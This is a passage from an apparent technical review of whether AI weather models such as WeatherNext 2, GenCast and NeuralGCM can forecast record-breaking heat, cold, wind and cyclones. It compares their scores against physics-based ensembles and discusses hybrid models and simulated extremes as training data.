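A simple statistical correction had a similar effect on the physics-based ensemble. Wessel and colleagues adjusted its temperature forecasts using errors from 2018 and 2019. When they fitted the correction to ERA5, the adjusted ensemble beat both operational AI ensembles across all weather when scored against ERA5. When they fitted it to HRES-fc0, the adjusted ensemble did no better against ERA5 than the raw one. Much of the difference between the models in these tests comes from how well each has learned the climate of the reference data, which is a different skill from forecasting unprecedented weather.

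The researchers also tried to correct the scores for disagreement between the datasets by treating it as random misclassification of records. With this correction, the AI ensembles scored better whichever dataset the researchers assumed to be true. This is weak evidence for the AI ensembles because the corrected scores were meant to estimate how the models would do against the assumed truth, yet direct scoring against ERA5 favored the physics-based ensemble at the highest thresholds. The pattern in the mountains also shows that the disagreement is partly systematic, which conflicts with treating it as random.

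### Station readings

Station readings offer a way to choose between the two datasets. Wessel and colleagues compared the 2022 forecasts with readings from 5,778 stations. A reading counted as a record if it broke the station's own 1979–2017 record for that month and time of day. For each station, they used the forecast from the nearest land grid cell within 30 km.

| Compared with the physics-based ensemble | WeatherNext 2 | Operational GenCast |
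|---|---|---|
| Improvement in the probability score for record heat, 3 days ahead (00 UTC) | 10% | 7% |
| Improvement in the probability score for record heat, 3.5 days ahead (12 UTC) | 19% | 16% |

The score is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if a record occurred and 0 if not. The AI ensembles also completely missed fewer records. Between 50 and 52 per cent of station records were hotter than every member of an AI ensemble, compared with 62 to 63 per cent for the physics-based ensemble.

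The station results agree with those against HRES-fc0, and they avoid comparing values in one gridded dataset with old records from another. They are not fully independent of the gridded results, because ERA5 and HRES-fc0 both incorporate the station readings. Local differences between a station and its grid cell probably also add to every model's misses.

The station test covers only heat and only ensembles, so it does not show whether HRES or the original GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi came closer to the temperatures stations recorded in 2020. Comparing those models with station readings would be the most direct way to resolve the reversal in ranking for heat and cold. The same comparison would be especially informative for wind, because station wind readings have less influence on the gridded data.

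## Whether AI ensembles also miss records

Zhang and colleagues predicted that AI ensembles would have much the same trouble with records as deterministic models, because both learn from ERA5. The results of the AI ensembles that did well against station readings are relevant to this prediction, since those ensembles had trained on ERA5 before their fine-tuning.

Two studies from October 2026 tested the prediction by comparing AI ensembles with the European Centre's physics-based ensemble, the Integrated Forecasting System (IFS) ensemble. The AI ensembles scored better on records in most comparisons. But a forecast can score well on rare events either by predicting the events that happen or by raising few false alarms, and only predicting the events shows that a network can forecast unprecedented weather.

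### Training a network to give a range of outcomes

To get a realistic range of outcomes instead of an average, developers need a training goal that rewards spread as well as accuracy. WeatherNext 2 was trained on the CRPS, which for an ensemble with members x₁, x₂ and so on and an outcome y is

CRPS = average of |xⱼ − y| − ½ × average of |xⱼ − xₖ| over all pairs of different members.

The first term penalizes members that are far from the outcome, and the second rewards differences between members. In the earlier example, the day has a 70 per cent chance of 36 °C and a 30 per cent chance of 41 °C. If every member forecasts the average, 37.5 °C, the expected score is 2.1 °C. If 70 per cent of the members forecast 36 °C and the rest forecast 41 °C, it falls to 1.05 °C. Training on this score therefore keeps the hot outcome in the forecast, whereas training on squared error would average it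 with the cooler one.

GenCast reaches the same goal by another route. It is a diffusion model, which turns random noise into a possible state of the weather through repeated refinement, so that fresh noise gives a different outcome. Each 12-hour step takes 20 rounds, according to Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*

Running a deterministic model from many slightly different starting states produces an ensemble with less computing, but it works less well. Almeida, Fernández-Torres and colleagues (2026) did this in *On the Predictive Skill of Artificial Intelligence-based Weather Models for Extreme Events* with GraphCast, FuXi and a third network, using 50 starting states and four ways of perturbing them. The ensembles narrowed but did not close the gap to the IFS ensemble. They also did worse than AIFS ENS, an AI ensemble from the European Centre that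 was trained to give probabilities. The choice of network mattered more than the perturbation method.

This suggests that the way a network is trained affects its forecasts of extremes, even when the archive is largely the same. The evidence is only suggestive, because AIFS ENS differs from the other networks in more than its training goal, and because Almeida and colleagues did not examine records separately. They studied high percentiles and two disasters of August 2022, the floods in Pakistan and the heatwave in China.

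### Scores that count misses and false alarms

Both October studies use proper scores, which are best on average when forecasters report the probabilities they actually believe. The Brier score is the squared difference between the forecast probability p and the outcome, 1 or 0. If the true chance is 30 per cent, the expected score is

(p − 0.3)² + 0.21,

so 30 per cent is the best forecast to issue. Someone who always announced a 90 per cent chance would score 0.57 instead of 0.21. On the days when a record fell, though, that exaggerator would score 0.01 and the honest forecaster 0.49, which is why neither study relies on those days alone.

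The Brier score ignores how far a forecast or an outcome goes past the record. The threshold-weighted CRPS takes this into account by adding up the squared differences in probability only for values beyond the threshold:

∫ [F(z) − 1(y ≤ z)]² dz, taken from the old record upwards.

One can get the same result by setting every forecast value and outcome below the old record equal to that record, then computing the ordinary CRPS.

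*Beyond the record* illustrates this with an old record of 40 °C and a forecast that follows a bell curve around 41 °C with a standard deviation of 1 °C. That forecast gives a new record a chance of about 84 per cent. Its scores depend on the temperature that follows:

| Temperature that occurs | Brier score | Threshold-weighted CRPS | Ordinary CRPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 °C | 0.03 | 1.45 °C | 1.45 °C |
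| 41 °C | 0.03 | 0.23 °C | 0.23 °C |
| 38 °C | 0.71 | 0.60 °C | 2.44 °C |

The Brier score is the same at 41 °C and 43 °C, while the weighted score penalizes the forecast for being too mild at 43 °C. At 38 °C no record is broken, and the weighted score penalizes the forecast only for the probability it placed above 40 °C, so the penalty would be the same at 39 °C or 30 °C.

The studies average these scores over all cases and report the percentage by which an AI ensemble improves on the IFS ensemble. In the 2022 data of *Beyond the record*, only about one land case in 940 was a heat record. False alarms can therefore make up a large part of the average, even if the forecast probabilities on most days are tiny.

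### Record heat in 2022

Wessel and colleagues scored forecasts of up to five days for about 352,000 land grid cells. Besides the raw IFS ensemble, they included the statistically corrected version. For each grid cell and lead time, the correction adjusts the ensemble's average for past bias and season, rescales its spread, and replaces the members with a bell curve. The results in the table use HRES-fc0 as the truth, and the ranking is less clear against ERA5:

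| Forecasts of record heat | WeatherNext 2 | Operational GenCast | Corrected IFS ensemble | Raw IFS ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Improvement in Brier score, 72 hours ahead | 24% | 21% | 14% | (baseline) |
| Records forecast per 100 that occurred, 72 hours ahead | about 103 | about 105 | about 139 | about 68 |
| Records hotter than every member, 12 to 120 hours ahead | 9–17% | 11–21% | 9–16% | 39–45% |

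The AI ensembles' lead over the IFS ensemble did not shrink for record temperatures. WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble by 23 per cent for the hottest tenth of past temperatures and by 24 per cent for records, and GenCast's improvement rose from 16 to 21 per cent. If the AI ensembles had trouble beyond the old record, these improvements should have been smaller for records. However, the IFS ensemble forecast about 88 of every 100 moderately hot cases but only 68 of every 100 records, so the AI forecasts could also have got somewhat worse for records and still kept their lead.

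Calibration is more informative because it compares each model with the outcomes instead of with another model. The AI ensembles forecast about as many records as occurred. The researchers also checked how far temperatures exceeded the records. In a calibrated ensemble, the observed excesses are spread evenly across the forecast range. For both AI models, the largest departure from an even distribution was less than 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the forecasts had a soft cap, the observed temperatures would have fallen more often near the top of the forecast range.

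The same applies to a version of GenCast trained only on ERA5 and tested on 2020. Scored against ERA5, it slightly over-forecast extremes, whereas a ceiling on its forecasts would make it under-forecast them.

However, some of the 2022 records were not new to WeatherNext 2. The study compares 2022 with records up to 2017, but the model had trained on data up to 2021. In a stable climate, roughly one in eleven of the 2022 records would already have been matched or beaten between 2018 and 2021, and recent warming makes the share higher. Most of them probably still exceeded anything the model had seen at that place and time of year, but the 2017 cutoff makes this a weaker test of extrapolation than it appears.

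In a perfect ensemble of 50, the real temperature would exceed every member about 2 per cent of the time, and more often for records, because these are cases that turned out hot. So the share of records above every member is not necessarily a fault in WeatherNext 2, where it was 9 to 17 per cent, but the IFS ensemble's 39 to 45 per cent is hard to explain this way. At short lead times, the IFS ensemble's spread was only 65 to 70 per cent of its typical error, although the two should be equal.

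The corrected IFS ensemble missed as few records as the AI ensembles did, partly because it forecast 39 per cent too many, which worsened its Brier score. The correction added no new information about the coming weather, yet it achieved more than half of WeatherNext 2's improvement over the raw ensemble. Much of the AI ensembles' lead over the raw IFS ensemble may therefore reflect the raw ensemble's local biases and narrow spread. The AI ensembles also beat the corrected ensemble in 279 of 280 combinations of model, score, threshold and lead time, which is better evidence of skill at forecasting the weather itself.

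The advantage varied by region. For records forecast three days ahead, WeatherNext 2 improved the Brier score by about 31 per cent in Asia but by only 9 to 12 per cent in Australia and the southern middle and high latitudes, where GenCast improved it by 1 to 2 per cent. A year has few independent heatwaves in any one region, so a handful of events could account for these differences.

During the July 2022 heatwave, temperatures in London, Paris and Brussels all exceeded their old records at midday UTC on 19 July. For London, the IFS and AI ensembles looked similar four and a half days ahead. Closer to the event, the IFS members clustered below the observed temperature, and at 36 and 12 hours ahead all of them were too cool. The AI ensembles, especially GenCast, still showed a substantial chance of temperatures near the observed one. For Brussels, the early AI forecasts were hotter than the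 observed temperature, which was itself above the 1979–2017 record.

### Further beyond the record

*Beyond the record* covers cold and wind as well as heat, at lead times of two to ten days and on a coarser grid. Its old records run to 2021, so none of its four AI ensembles had trained on a more extreme ERA5 value for the same grid cell and month at the hours scored. This separates new records from the training data more cleanly than the boundary Wessel and colleagues used.

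The study also moves the threshold outwards in steps, measured in standard deviations of past monthly extremes. The table gives the range across the four AI ensembles of the improvement in threshold-weighted CRPS over the IFS ensemble, with ERA5 as the truth:

| | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, 2 days ahead | 18–34% | 55–62% |
| Heat, 10 days ahead | 2–10% | 26–46% |
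| Cold, 2 days ahead | 34–41% | 20–42% |

For heat, the AI ensembles' lead over the IFS ensemble grew with distance from the old record. For cold forecast two days ahead, it shrank for three of the models and grew for WeatherNext 2. U-Cast fell about 4 per cent behind the IFS ensemble on cold, but only at ten days and the most distant threshold.

The AI models' growing lead on heat is due in large part to the IFS ensemble's errors. Two days ahead, that ensemble forecast about 830 cases beyond the most distant heat threshold for every 100 that occurred in ERA5. Wessel and colleagues found that it forecast too few records, but they used a lower threshold, a finer grid and HRES-fc0 as the truth. The IFS ensemble therefore does worse than the AI models in both studies, but for nearly opposite reasons, and the ERA5 thresholds may add to its errors here.

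The AI ensembles disagreed at that distance. For every 100 cases that occurred, ArchesWeatherGen forecast 64 and WeatherNext 2 forecast 68, whereas U-Cast forecast 222 and GenCast-mini 252. These ratios do not reliably measure calibration, because only 28 such heat cases occurred, in neighbouring cells and times that may belong to very few heatwaves. The contrast between models, however, does not depend on the number of cases. U-Cast gave extreme heat about three and a half times as much probability as ArchesWeatherGen, although both had trained on ERA5 data ending in 2019 or slightly earlier. If the archive alone set the limit, it should have limited both models.

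The AI models did less well on wind. Two days ahead, ArchesWeatherGen, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 improved on the IFS ensemble by 16 to 19 per cent at the old record, but GenCast-mini, a small, coarse version of GenCast for modest computers, was 29 per cent worse. The study's researchers warn against judging the full model by it. Ten days ahead, at two standard deviations beyond the record, U-Cast and WeatherNext 2 were about 5 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble, and only ArchesWeatherGen still did better.

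The loss of skill on extreme wind fits the general concern about extrapolation, but the models don't always underpredict extremes, as they would if their forecasts were capped. At the same lead time and threshold, WeatherNext 2 forecast more than five times as many extreme wind cases as occurred, and GenCast-mini nearly seven times as many.

### How much of the gain comes from days without a record

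*Beyond the record* divides each improvement into a part from cases where the threshold was crossed and a part from cases where it was not. For WeatherNext 2's forecasts of record heat two days ahead, about 99 per cent of the improvement came from cases in which no record fell. On the records that did fall, its threshold-weighted score was almost the same as the IFS ensemble's. The researchers also computed the ordinary CRPS on observed records alone, and on this measure WeatherNext 2 was slightly worse, at 1.345 °C against 1.305 °C:

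| WeatherNext 2 against the IFS ensemble, heat, 2 days ahead | At the old record | Two standard deviations beyond it |
|---|---|---|
| Cases that occurred | 5,129 | 28 |
| Threshold-weighted CRPS, all cases | 20.8% better | 60.9% better |
| Ordinary CRPS, observed cases only | 3.1% worse | 17.9% worse |

Avoiding false alarms is useful, because people stop listening to a warning service that keeps forecasting records that never come, but it is weak evidence that a model can extrapolate. A model that could never forecast a value beyond the old record would raise no false alarms, and could score better overall than a model that raised many. At the most distant heat threshold, WeatherNext 2, ArchesWeatherGen and GenCast-mini all did worse than the IFS ensemble on the cases that occurred but better overall. A model capped at the old record could produce the same pattern. GenCast-mini was clearly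 not capped, since it forecast too many cases beyond the threshold. For the other two, 28 cases are too few to tell whether they were capped.

The scores on observed cases have their own bias, because the IFS ensemble gains on them by predicting extreme heat too often. They also use ERA5 as the truth instead of HRES-fc0, WeatherNext 2's own reference. When Wessel and colleagues used HRES-fc0, the average of WeatherNext 2's members was clearly closer to the observed heat records than the average of the IFS members. Neither WeatherNext 2's 3.1 per cent deficit nor its 20.8 per cent gain is therefore good evidence of whether it handles real records better or worse than the IFS ensemble.

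The other three AI ensembles give firmer support. At the old heat record, 54 to 58 per cent of their improvement came from cases without a new record, and more than two-fifths came from cases where the record was broken. However, scoring against ERA5 favours these three models.

Cold records provide the most direct evidence of skill far outside the local range. In forecasts made two days ahead, all four AI ensembles had a lower threshold-weighted error than the IFS ensemble on the 203 cases in which the temperature fell more than two standard deviations below the old record. WeatherNext 2's average error on these cases was 0.38 °C, about half the IFS ensemble's 0.74 °C, which more than offset its slightly larger error from false alarms. Many of the cases may belong to the same few cold spells, since the cold records of 2022 on land were concentrated in South America, but WeatherNext 2's result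 can't be explained by a tendency to avoid forecasting extremes.

The two ways of scoring also give different results for wind. ArchesWeatherGen and U-Cast improved both record scores two days ahead, but their ordinary CRPS on observed wind records was 31 and 27 per cent worse than the IFS ensemble's. Part of this gap reflects a general weakness, because their ordinary CRPS across all wind was also nearly 20 per cent worse. Like the deterministic models, they did even worse on records, but the extra deficit is smaller than the 31 and 27 per cent figures suggest.

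### Tropical cyclones

Chalumeau and colleagues tested AI ensembles on 178 tropical cyclones that reached hurricane strength. For 125 storms from 2021–2023, they ran GenCast and FourCastNet 3 (a probabilistic successor to FourCastNet), both trained only on ERA5. For 53 storms from 2025, they used archived forecasts from the operational GenCast and from FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2. Each forecast began 12 hours before the storm's first wind report and ran for 15 days.

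The researchers scored the tracks by turning each ensemble's storm positions into a probability map and checking how much of the probability lay around the true position. FGN did better than the IFS ensemble on about 90 per cent of the 41 storms from 2025 with enough data to compare, and the operational GenCast did better on 78 per cent. The lead was smaller for the 106 comparable storms of 2021–2023, with GenCast ahead on 68 per cent and FourCastNet 3 on 58 per cent. In 2025, the AI models also placed the areas of strongest wind and lowest pressure more accurately at nearly all lead times.

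In TCBench, however, a separate 2026 benchmark that Chalumeau and colleagues discuss, an American physics-based ensemble predicted cyclone tracks more accurately than the AI ensembles tested. Chalumeau and colleagues' own test also includes only storms that formed, so an ensemble would not lose points for predicting cyclones that never formed.

The AI ensembles FGN and operational GenCast still underestimated the strongest winds in HRES-fc0 at short and intermediate lead times, while the IFS ensemble stayed within 10 per cent. Averaging the members' wind maps can't have caused this, because the researchers took the maximum from each member before averaging. The range of the training data is also an unlikely cause, because the average peak in HRES-fc0 was 19.5 metres per second, well below hurricane strength, and ERA5 contains plenty of winds that strong.

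Chalumeau and colleagues point to a different influence of the training data, ERA5, which underestimates the winds of tropical cyclones. The networks may have learned from it to make cyclones too weak. The AI models' winds and pressures were closer to ERA5's than to those of HRES-fc0, even after fine-tuning on HRES-fc0, but the researchers caution that this resemblance does not prove the explanation. If it is right, the deterministic models' weak record winds could have a similar cause, and adding more ERA5 years with stronger storms would only partly correct them.

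FGN and GenCast reproduced the link between wind and pressure better than the strength of either. Lower pressure went with stronger wind almost as consistently as in HRES-fc0, with rank correlations of −0.83 for FGN and −0.84 for GenCast, against −0.88 for HRES-fc0. Rank correlation is a looser test than the balance of forces that FourCastNet's storms failed to meet, because a model can order winds and pressures correctly and still produce the wrong wind for a given pressure.

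None of this directly tests the failure that Sun and colleagues produced by removing strong storms from FourCastNet's training data, because the 178 storms only had to reach hurricane strength, as many storms in the training data had.

### What the October studies claim, and the reply still to come

Wessel and colleagues write that their results "do not rule out limitations" in extrapolation, but show that any such limitations do not currently make AI forecasts of record heat worse than those of the operational physics-based ensemble. They used the 2022 version of that ensemble, the IFS, and the European Centre has since increased its resolution. They also leave open whether AI models can forecast unprecedented cyclones or rainfall, which are rarer and less smooth than temperature.

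*Beyond the record* claims more broadly that its findings challenge the general view that AI models cannot forecast beyond local records, but it does not explain the result either. The four AI ensembles differ in design, training years and starting data, and the researchers say they compared available systems "without isolating a causal benefit of probabilistic training". Translocation could also explain the AI ensembles' success on records, even if they cannot forecast weather more extreme than anything in the global archive.

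The two studies do refute, at least for heat, the inference that models trained on the same archive must fail in the same way. These ensembles were trained on ERA5 and still gave realistic probabilities to local records. If Zhang and colleagues meant only that AI ensembles would have some difficulty with extrapolation, their prediction is harder to test, because an ensemble can have that difficulty and still beat the IFS ensemble. The wind results are compatible with this weaker claim.

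Zhang and Engelke do not appear to have published the evaluation of AI ensembles that Dumé reported in June 2026, or a reply to either October study. The closest thing to a reply is a paper on deterministic models by Biegert and colleagues from the same month, which Zhang co-wrote but Engelke did not. Biegert and colleagues conclude that HRES's lead on records "appears to be specific to" scoring only the records that occurred. This is a notable concession from Zhang, the first author of the Geneva–KIT study, although the paper does not discuss whether the AI models can extrapolate.

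Answering this directly would require retraining an AI ensemble without certain extremes, as Wessel and colleagues recommend. They also suggest testing AI models on large sets of simulated weather, where researchers can find physically plausible heatwaves that appear nowhere in the historical record.

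## Why physical equations might extrapolate, and how AI models could be improved

AI ensembles have forecast many local records well, but the Geneva–KIT explanation must also include a reason why a physics-based model should do better. The reason, given in its fourth premise, is that physical equations are not limited to the range of past observations. Zhang and colleagues write that physical principles allow models like HRES to extrapolate. This is true of the basic equations, but a weather model also contains approximations that its developers tuned on past weather, and those can go wrong in unprecedented conditions much as a neural network can.

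### How a physics-based model reaches a new temperature

Along with the conservation laws for mass, momentum and energy, the basic equations include the gas law, which links pressure to density and temperature:

p = ρRT,

where p is the pressure, ρ the density, T the absolute temperature and R a constant. Nobody derived these laws from the weather of 1979–2017. Physicists tested them in laboratories over a far wider range of temperatures and pressures than the weather reaches, so for the gas law a record heatwave is not an extreme case at all.

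A drought shows how such laws can lead a model to a temperature it has never produced. The energy Q that the ground gains from sunlight and infrared radiation has to go somewhere:

Q = H + E + G.

H heats the air, E evaporates water from soil and plants, and G warms the ground below. When the soil dries out, E falls, and H has to rise to make up the sum.

Suppose Q averages 500 watts per square metre for eight hours and turbulence mixes the heat evenly through the lowest 2 km of air. Warming that air by 1 °C takes about 2.2 million joules per square metre.

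| | Moist soil | Dry soil |
|---|---|---|
| Evaporating water (E) | 300 W/m² | 50 W/m² |
| Warming the ground (G) | 50 W/m² | 50 W/m² |
| Heating the air (H) | 150 W/m² | 400 W/m² |
| Rise in air temperature | 2.0 °C | 5.2 °C |

If the air starts at 33 °C, it reaches 35 °C over the moist soil and about 38 °C over the dry soil. A model that had never produced more than 37 °C at that place would now produce about 38 °C, using the same equations as on any other day. The heat also dries the soil further, so the next day can be hotter still.

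### What may not carry over

Conservation of energy determines the total amount of energy but not how it is divided. A physical model calculates the division using formulas for how fast drying soil and plants lose water and how high turbulence carries the heat. Developers adjust these formulas until they work well on past weather.

If the formula has the dry soil evaporate water at 100 watts per square metre instead of 50, the air warms by 4.6 °C instead of 5.2 °C. If the model mixes the heat through 2.5 km of air instead of 2 km, the air warms by 4.2 °C. Both versions conserve energy, but both underpredict the record temperature. The conservation law still limits the error, because the air can't receive more than the 450 watts per square metre that remain after the ground absorbs some of the energy. A network has no such limit unless its developers build one in.

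Messori and colleagues warn that approximations suited to most conditions may be less accurate in extremes, because different processes can drive extremes. Physics-based models have well-documented difficulty with turbulence in calm night air, as Wessel and colleagues point out, and this turbulence matters for record cold. Finite resolution also causes errors. For the cold front that crossed the High Plains in December 2022, high-resolution physical models produced the sharp temperature contrast that the AI models missed, but they still made it too weak. A simulation with a 600-metre grid improved the front's structure but moved the front too slowly.

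Scientists also cannot fully check a physical model in conditions that have never occurred. Beucler, Neelin and colleagues (2026) make this point about climate models in *Artificial Intelligence Pathways from Weather to Climate*. These models share their basic equations but give different estimates of how much the Earth warms for a given rise in carbon dioxide.

The fourth premise is therefore true about bounds, but it is a weaker reason to expect accurate forecasts. The IFS ensemble solves the same equations as HRES, yet it did worse than AI ensembles on record heat.

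### Separating physics from resolution and starting state

HRES differs from GraphCast in more than its equations. It has a finer grid, and in the main test it started from a different estimate of the atmosphere. Zhang and colleagues' check with the operational AI models removed much of the difference in starting data but not the difference in resolution.

Resolution affects how well both AI and physics-based models forecast the strongest local values. Messori and colleagues describe a comparison with Californian weather stations in which AI models forecast surface winds about as well as HRES, but a physics-based regional model with finer resolution clearly beat the AI models. They also describe a regional AI model with a 6 km grid that forecast extreme rain from atmospheric rivers, which are long bands of moist air, better than both the European Centre's model and its 31 km parent model.

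The European Centre has already run forecasts that would be a suitable control. These ten-day, physics-based research forecasts start from ERA5, use the model version that produced ERA5, and have a 0.25-degree grid. *WeatherBench 2* describes them as a like-for-like baseline for AI models that start from ERA5. Its developers downloaded the forecasts for 2020, the main test year of the Geneva–KIT study, but Zhang and colleagues did not include them.

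Scoring these forecasts and GraphCast's against ERA5 on the same records would remove the differences in grid, starting state and reference data. If the older physical model still clearly beat GraphCast, physics would be the leading explanation for HRES's advantage. If its lead disappeared, the advantage must have come from something else, such as HRES's finer grid, its newer model version or the reference data. The physical forecast would still be a single run, while GraphCast forecasts an average. The precision–recall curves would therefore be the most useful comparison, since a single run should do worse than a good average on them.

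### Hybrid models

Of the remedies that Zhang and colleagues propose, combining physical equations with neural networks is the closest to their fourth premise. NeuralGCM, a hybrid model from Google, solves the equations for large-scale motion, temperature and water in the conventional way. A neural network trained to reduce forecast errors against ERA5 then adds corrections for processes that the grid cannot resolve.

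If HRES can forecast records because of the equations, they should help NeuralGCM too. In the most direct test, Wessel and colleagues compared NeuralGCM with the IFS ensemble for 2020 on a 1.5-degree grid. They used the temperature roughly 1.5 km above sea level because NeuralGCM doesn't forecast the temperature near the ground. NeuralGCM did better at most heat thresholds, but for records the difference was not statistically significant.

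NeuralGCM's result is respectable, but it doesn't show that keeping the physical equations helps with records. In the same year, GenCast, which was trained on ERA5 and has no physical equations, clearly beat the IFS ensemble on record heat near the ground when scored against ERA5. The two results are for different heights, and temperature is easier to forecast at NeuralGCM's level, where soil and shallow turbulence matter less.

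The learned part of a hybrid model can also undo some of what the equations guarantee. *Gray Swan Factory* (Hakim and Agrawal, 2026) used a version of NeuralGCM that had to be modified to conserve the total mass of dry air.

Where developers put the network may therefore matter as much as whether they keep the equations. Beucler and colleagues describe a land model that learns from observations how snow behaves but enforces the conservation of water and energy. They argue that today's snow, from lowlands to mountains and from the tropics to the poles, probably already spans the conditions a warmer world will bring. The design therefore relies on translocation, with the model applying what it learned in one place to another.

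Other hybrids let an AI model predict the large-scale pattern and a physical model fill in the detail. Canadian researchers added a term to their physics-based model that nudges its large-scale winds and temperatures towards GraphCast's forecast. This improved the forecasts and kept the fine detail, according to Messori and colleagues. For the July 2023 floods in northern China, a regional physical model gave useful forecasts of 400 mm of rain up to 8.5 days ahead when Pangu-Weather supplied the conditions at the edges of its region, compared with 3 days when an American physics-based model supplied them.

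The flood result is the best evidence here that a remedy can improve the forecast of a real, very extreme event, but it is only one event. It fits the earlier cases in which AI models got the place and timing right but the intensity wrong.

Networks that correct a finished physical forecast have a longer track record. During the 2022 Beijing Winter Olympics, one such system cut HRES's errors over mountainous terrain by 48 per cent for temperature and 29 per cent for wind speed. But these networks learn from past forecast errors, so a record-breaking event can fall outside their training data. Messori and colleagues caution that hybrids can still become less skilful in extreme or atypical conditions.

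### Networks that respect physical laws

Developers can also keep a pure network and push it towards physically consistent output. A physics-informed network has a term in its training goal that penalizes violations:

training loss = forecast error + λ × (violation of the law)²,

where λ sets how much the violation counts. This works only as far as the training examples reach, because nothing enforces the law on a state unlike them. A stricter design adjusts every output so that the law holds exactly, in training and afterwards.

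ACE2, a network that imitates physics-based climate models, takes the stricter approach for the global mass of dry air and the global water budget. These constraints help keep simulations realistic over decades, but they do little to constrain the forecast for a single hot afternoon. In the drought example, the moist and dry columns of the table both conserve energy, so a network could conserve energy and still predict the wrong one.

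A network can also satisfy some physical laws and break others. Beucler and colleagues describe a test in which researchers coupled ACE2 to a simple physical ocean and suddenly quadrupled the carbon dioxide. The simulated atmosphere reached its new, hotter equilibrium within about 90 days, far faster than the ocean could warm, which violated the conservation of energy. The training data included normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, but no sudden change from one level to another.

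Messori and colleagues list physical constraints among the remedies that remain largely untested for unprecedented events. They note that in the European windstorm Poly, an AI model called Bris missed the strongest winds near the centre and violated basic balances between forces. The two faults may be connected, but FourCastNet could forecast strong cyclones fairly well even though its forecasts did not satisfy the corresponding balance.

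### Simulated extremes as training data

If a lack of examples is the problem, the obvious remedy is to make more. Physics-based climate models can simulate thousands of years of weather, including heatwaves hotter than any in ERA5. Ensemble boosting produces such heatwaves with less computing. Researchers pick a simulated heatwave, go back to shortly before its peak, change the state very slightly and rerun the model many times. Some of the reruns are hotter than the original.

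Zhang and colleagues support this proposal with the cyclone experiment, but the strong storms that helped FourCastNet were real ones from ERA5. The experiment therefore does not show whether simulated storms are good enough.

ACE2 offers some evidence from simulated data. After training on climates with normal, doubled and quadrupled carbon dioxide, it reproduced the heaviest rain of an unseen climate with tripled carbon dioxide better than a coarse version of the physical model did. A later version trained on simulations in which sea temperatures and carbon dioxide varied independently. It handled new combinations of the two better than its two predecessors, with about 25 per cent fewer training samples than either, so variety evidently mattered more than quantity. But the researchers judged ACE2 by how well it matched another model's climate statistics, which does not show whether it can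 forecast individual record-breaking events.

Simulated weather also carries the biases of the model that produced it. When Aurora's developers trained it on more datasets, its forecasts of most variables improved, but poorly matched data made some worse.

#### Rare event sampling guided by AI

Ordinary simulation produces extremes slowly because nearly all the computing goes into unremarkable weather. In *AI-Boosted Rare Event Sampling to Characterize Extreme Weather*, Lancelin, Wikner and colleagues (2025) use a neural network to help choose which simulations to continue, while PlaSim, a relatively simple climate model, computes all the weather. They start 400 PlaSim runs on 2 July and look for an exceptionally hot week beginning on 1 August over France or the American Midwest. At set times, the network, which was trained on 100 years of PlaSim weather, forecasts whether each run is heading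 for strong heat. The algorithm copies the runs that are, drops others, and accounts for the copying so that the final probabilities are correct.

To check the method, the team ran PlaSim 50,000 times without any guidance:

| Method | Result compared with the 50,000 runs |
|---|---|
| 400 unguided PlaSim runs | Accurate only for heatwaves expected up to about once in 50 years |
| Sampling guided by current temperature instead of a forecast | Levels off beyond about once in 100 years, wrongly suggesting a maximum |
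| The network alone, run 50,000 times | Wrong even for heatwaves expected about once a decade |
| 400 PlaSim runs guided by the network | Accurate up to once in 50,000 years |

For heatwaves expected once in 10,000 years, the guided method was generally more than 100 times as efficient. The exception was the precision of the probabilities for France, where the gain peaked at about 25 times and fell to 10 for the rarest events.

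On its own, the network could not produce extremes at the right frequency, but it could identify which runs were more likely to end in one. Similarly, deterministic AI forecasts contain useful information about coming records even when their predicted values are too mild. The network also does not include soil moisture, and Lancelin and colleagues suspect this omission may explain part of the difference between the two regions.

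This method generates extremes and estimates their probability inside PlaSim. The researchers did not use it to forecast a real heatwave, and they ran PlaSim without a warming trend. They suggest training AI models on the resulting catalogues of extremes, but have not yet done so. Pedram Hassanzadeh, one of the researchers, told the University of Chicago that the next step is to connect a state-of-the-art physical model to an AI model that has learned from real weather.

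#### Generated rainstorms

StormGen generates storms without a physical model. In the test that withheld 96 extreme storm periods, 34.4 per cent of its versions of a typical withheld storm came within a factor of 1.25 of both the real duration and the real peak rainfall. According to *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, this share did not fall systematically for the more severe storms. It would be expected to fall if the network could not generate storms much more extreme than those in its training data.

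For Hurricane Harvey, StormGen produced 64 continuations from a single hour of rainfall near landfall. Over two river catchments north of central Houston, their median rainfall was 268 mm in 24 hours, compared with 168 mm in the reference data. StormGen reached extreme amounts and, if anything, overestimated them. The reference data come from an American weather model that blends in observations, not from rain gauges.

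The paper also reports that extra storms make a short local record more useful for flood planning. That claim is premature, because the catalogue experiment used altered versions of past storms in place of StormGen's output. StormGen's tests all cover generating storms on request, not forecasting them.

#### Turning one hurricane into another

Hakim and Agrawal searched for an extreme directly. Hurricane Fiona moved north to Canada in September 2022, and they asked what small change to the atmosphere two days earlier would have sent it into the east coast of the United States, as happened with Hurricane Sandy in 2012. NeuralGCM lets a computer calculate how each starting value affects the forecast, so they could adjust the starting state in 1,000 steps to lower the pressure at the chosen place, with a penalty to discourage large changes.

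The altered Fiona turned west and reached 919 hPa, compared with 976 hPa in the unaltered forecast and 940 hPa for Sandy. When the researchers ran the same starting state on a finer grid, the storm still reached 929 hPa. None of 1,000 random changes of similar size produced a comparable storm. Most of the effect came from changes to the surrounding weather, especially a trough of cold air that merged with the hurricane.

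The storm's intensity depends on the strength of the penalty, which the researchers call an arbitrary choice. Its pressure fell to about 940 hPa with a penalty five times as strong, and to 896 hPa with none. The cold trough was about as cold as any that weather balloons had measured nearby at that time of year, so the storm may be close to the limit of what is possible. The model's coarse grid can't resolve the core of a hurricane, and the unaltered forecast made Fiona far too weak.

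Hakim and Agrawal say their method finds extremes that are possible in a model but doesn't give their probabilities. They mention synthetic training data as one use. They also cite work by Whittaker and Di Luca, who used the same technique to produce a version of the 2021 heatwave in western North America that was 3.7 °C hotter than the most extreme member of a 75-member ensemble. It is still unknown whether training on such cases would improve forecasts of real records. A network could also learn the generating model's mistakes, and searching for the most extreme result may well favour states in which those mistakes are large.

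### Methods from extreme-value statistics

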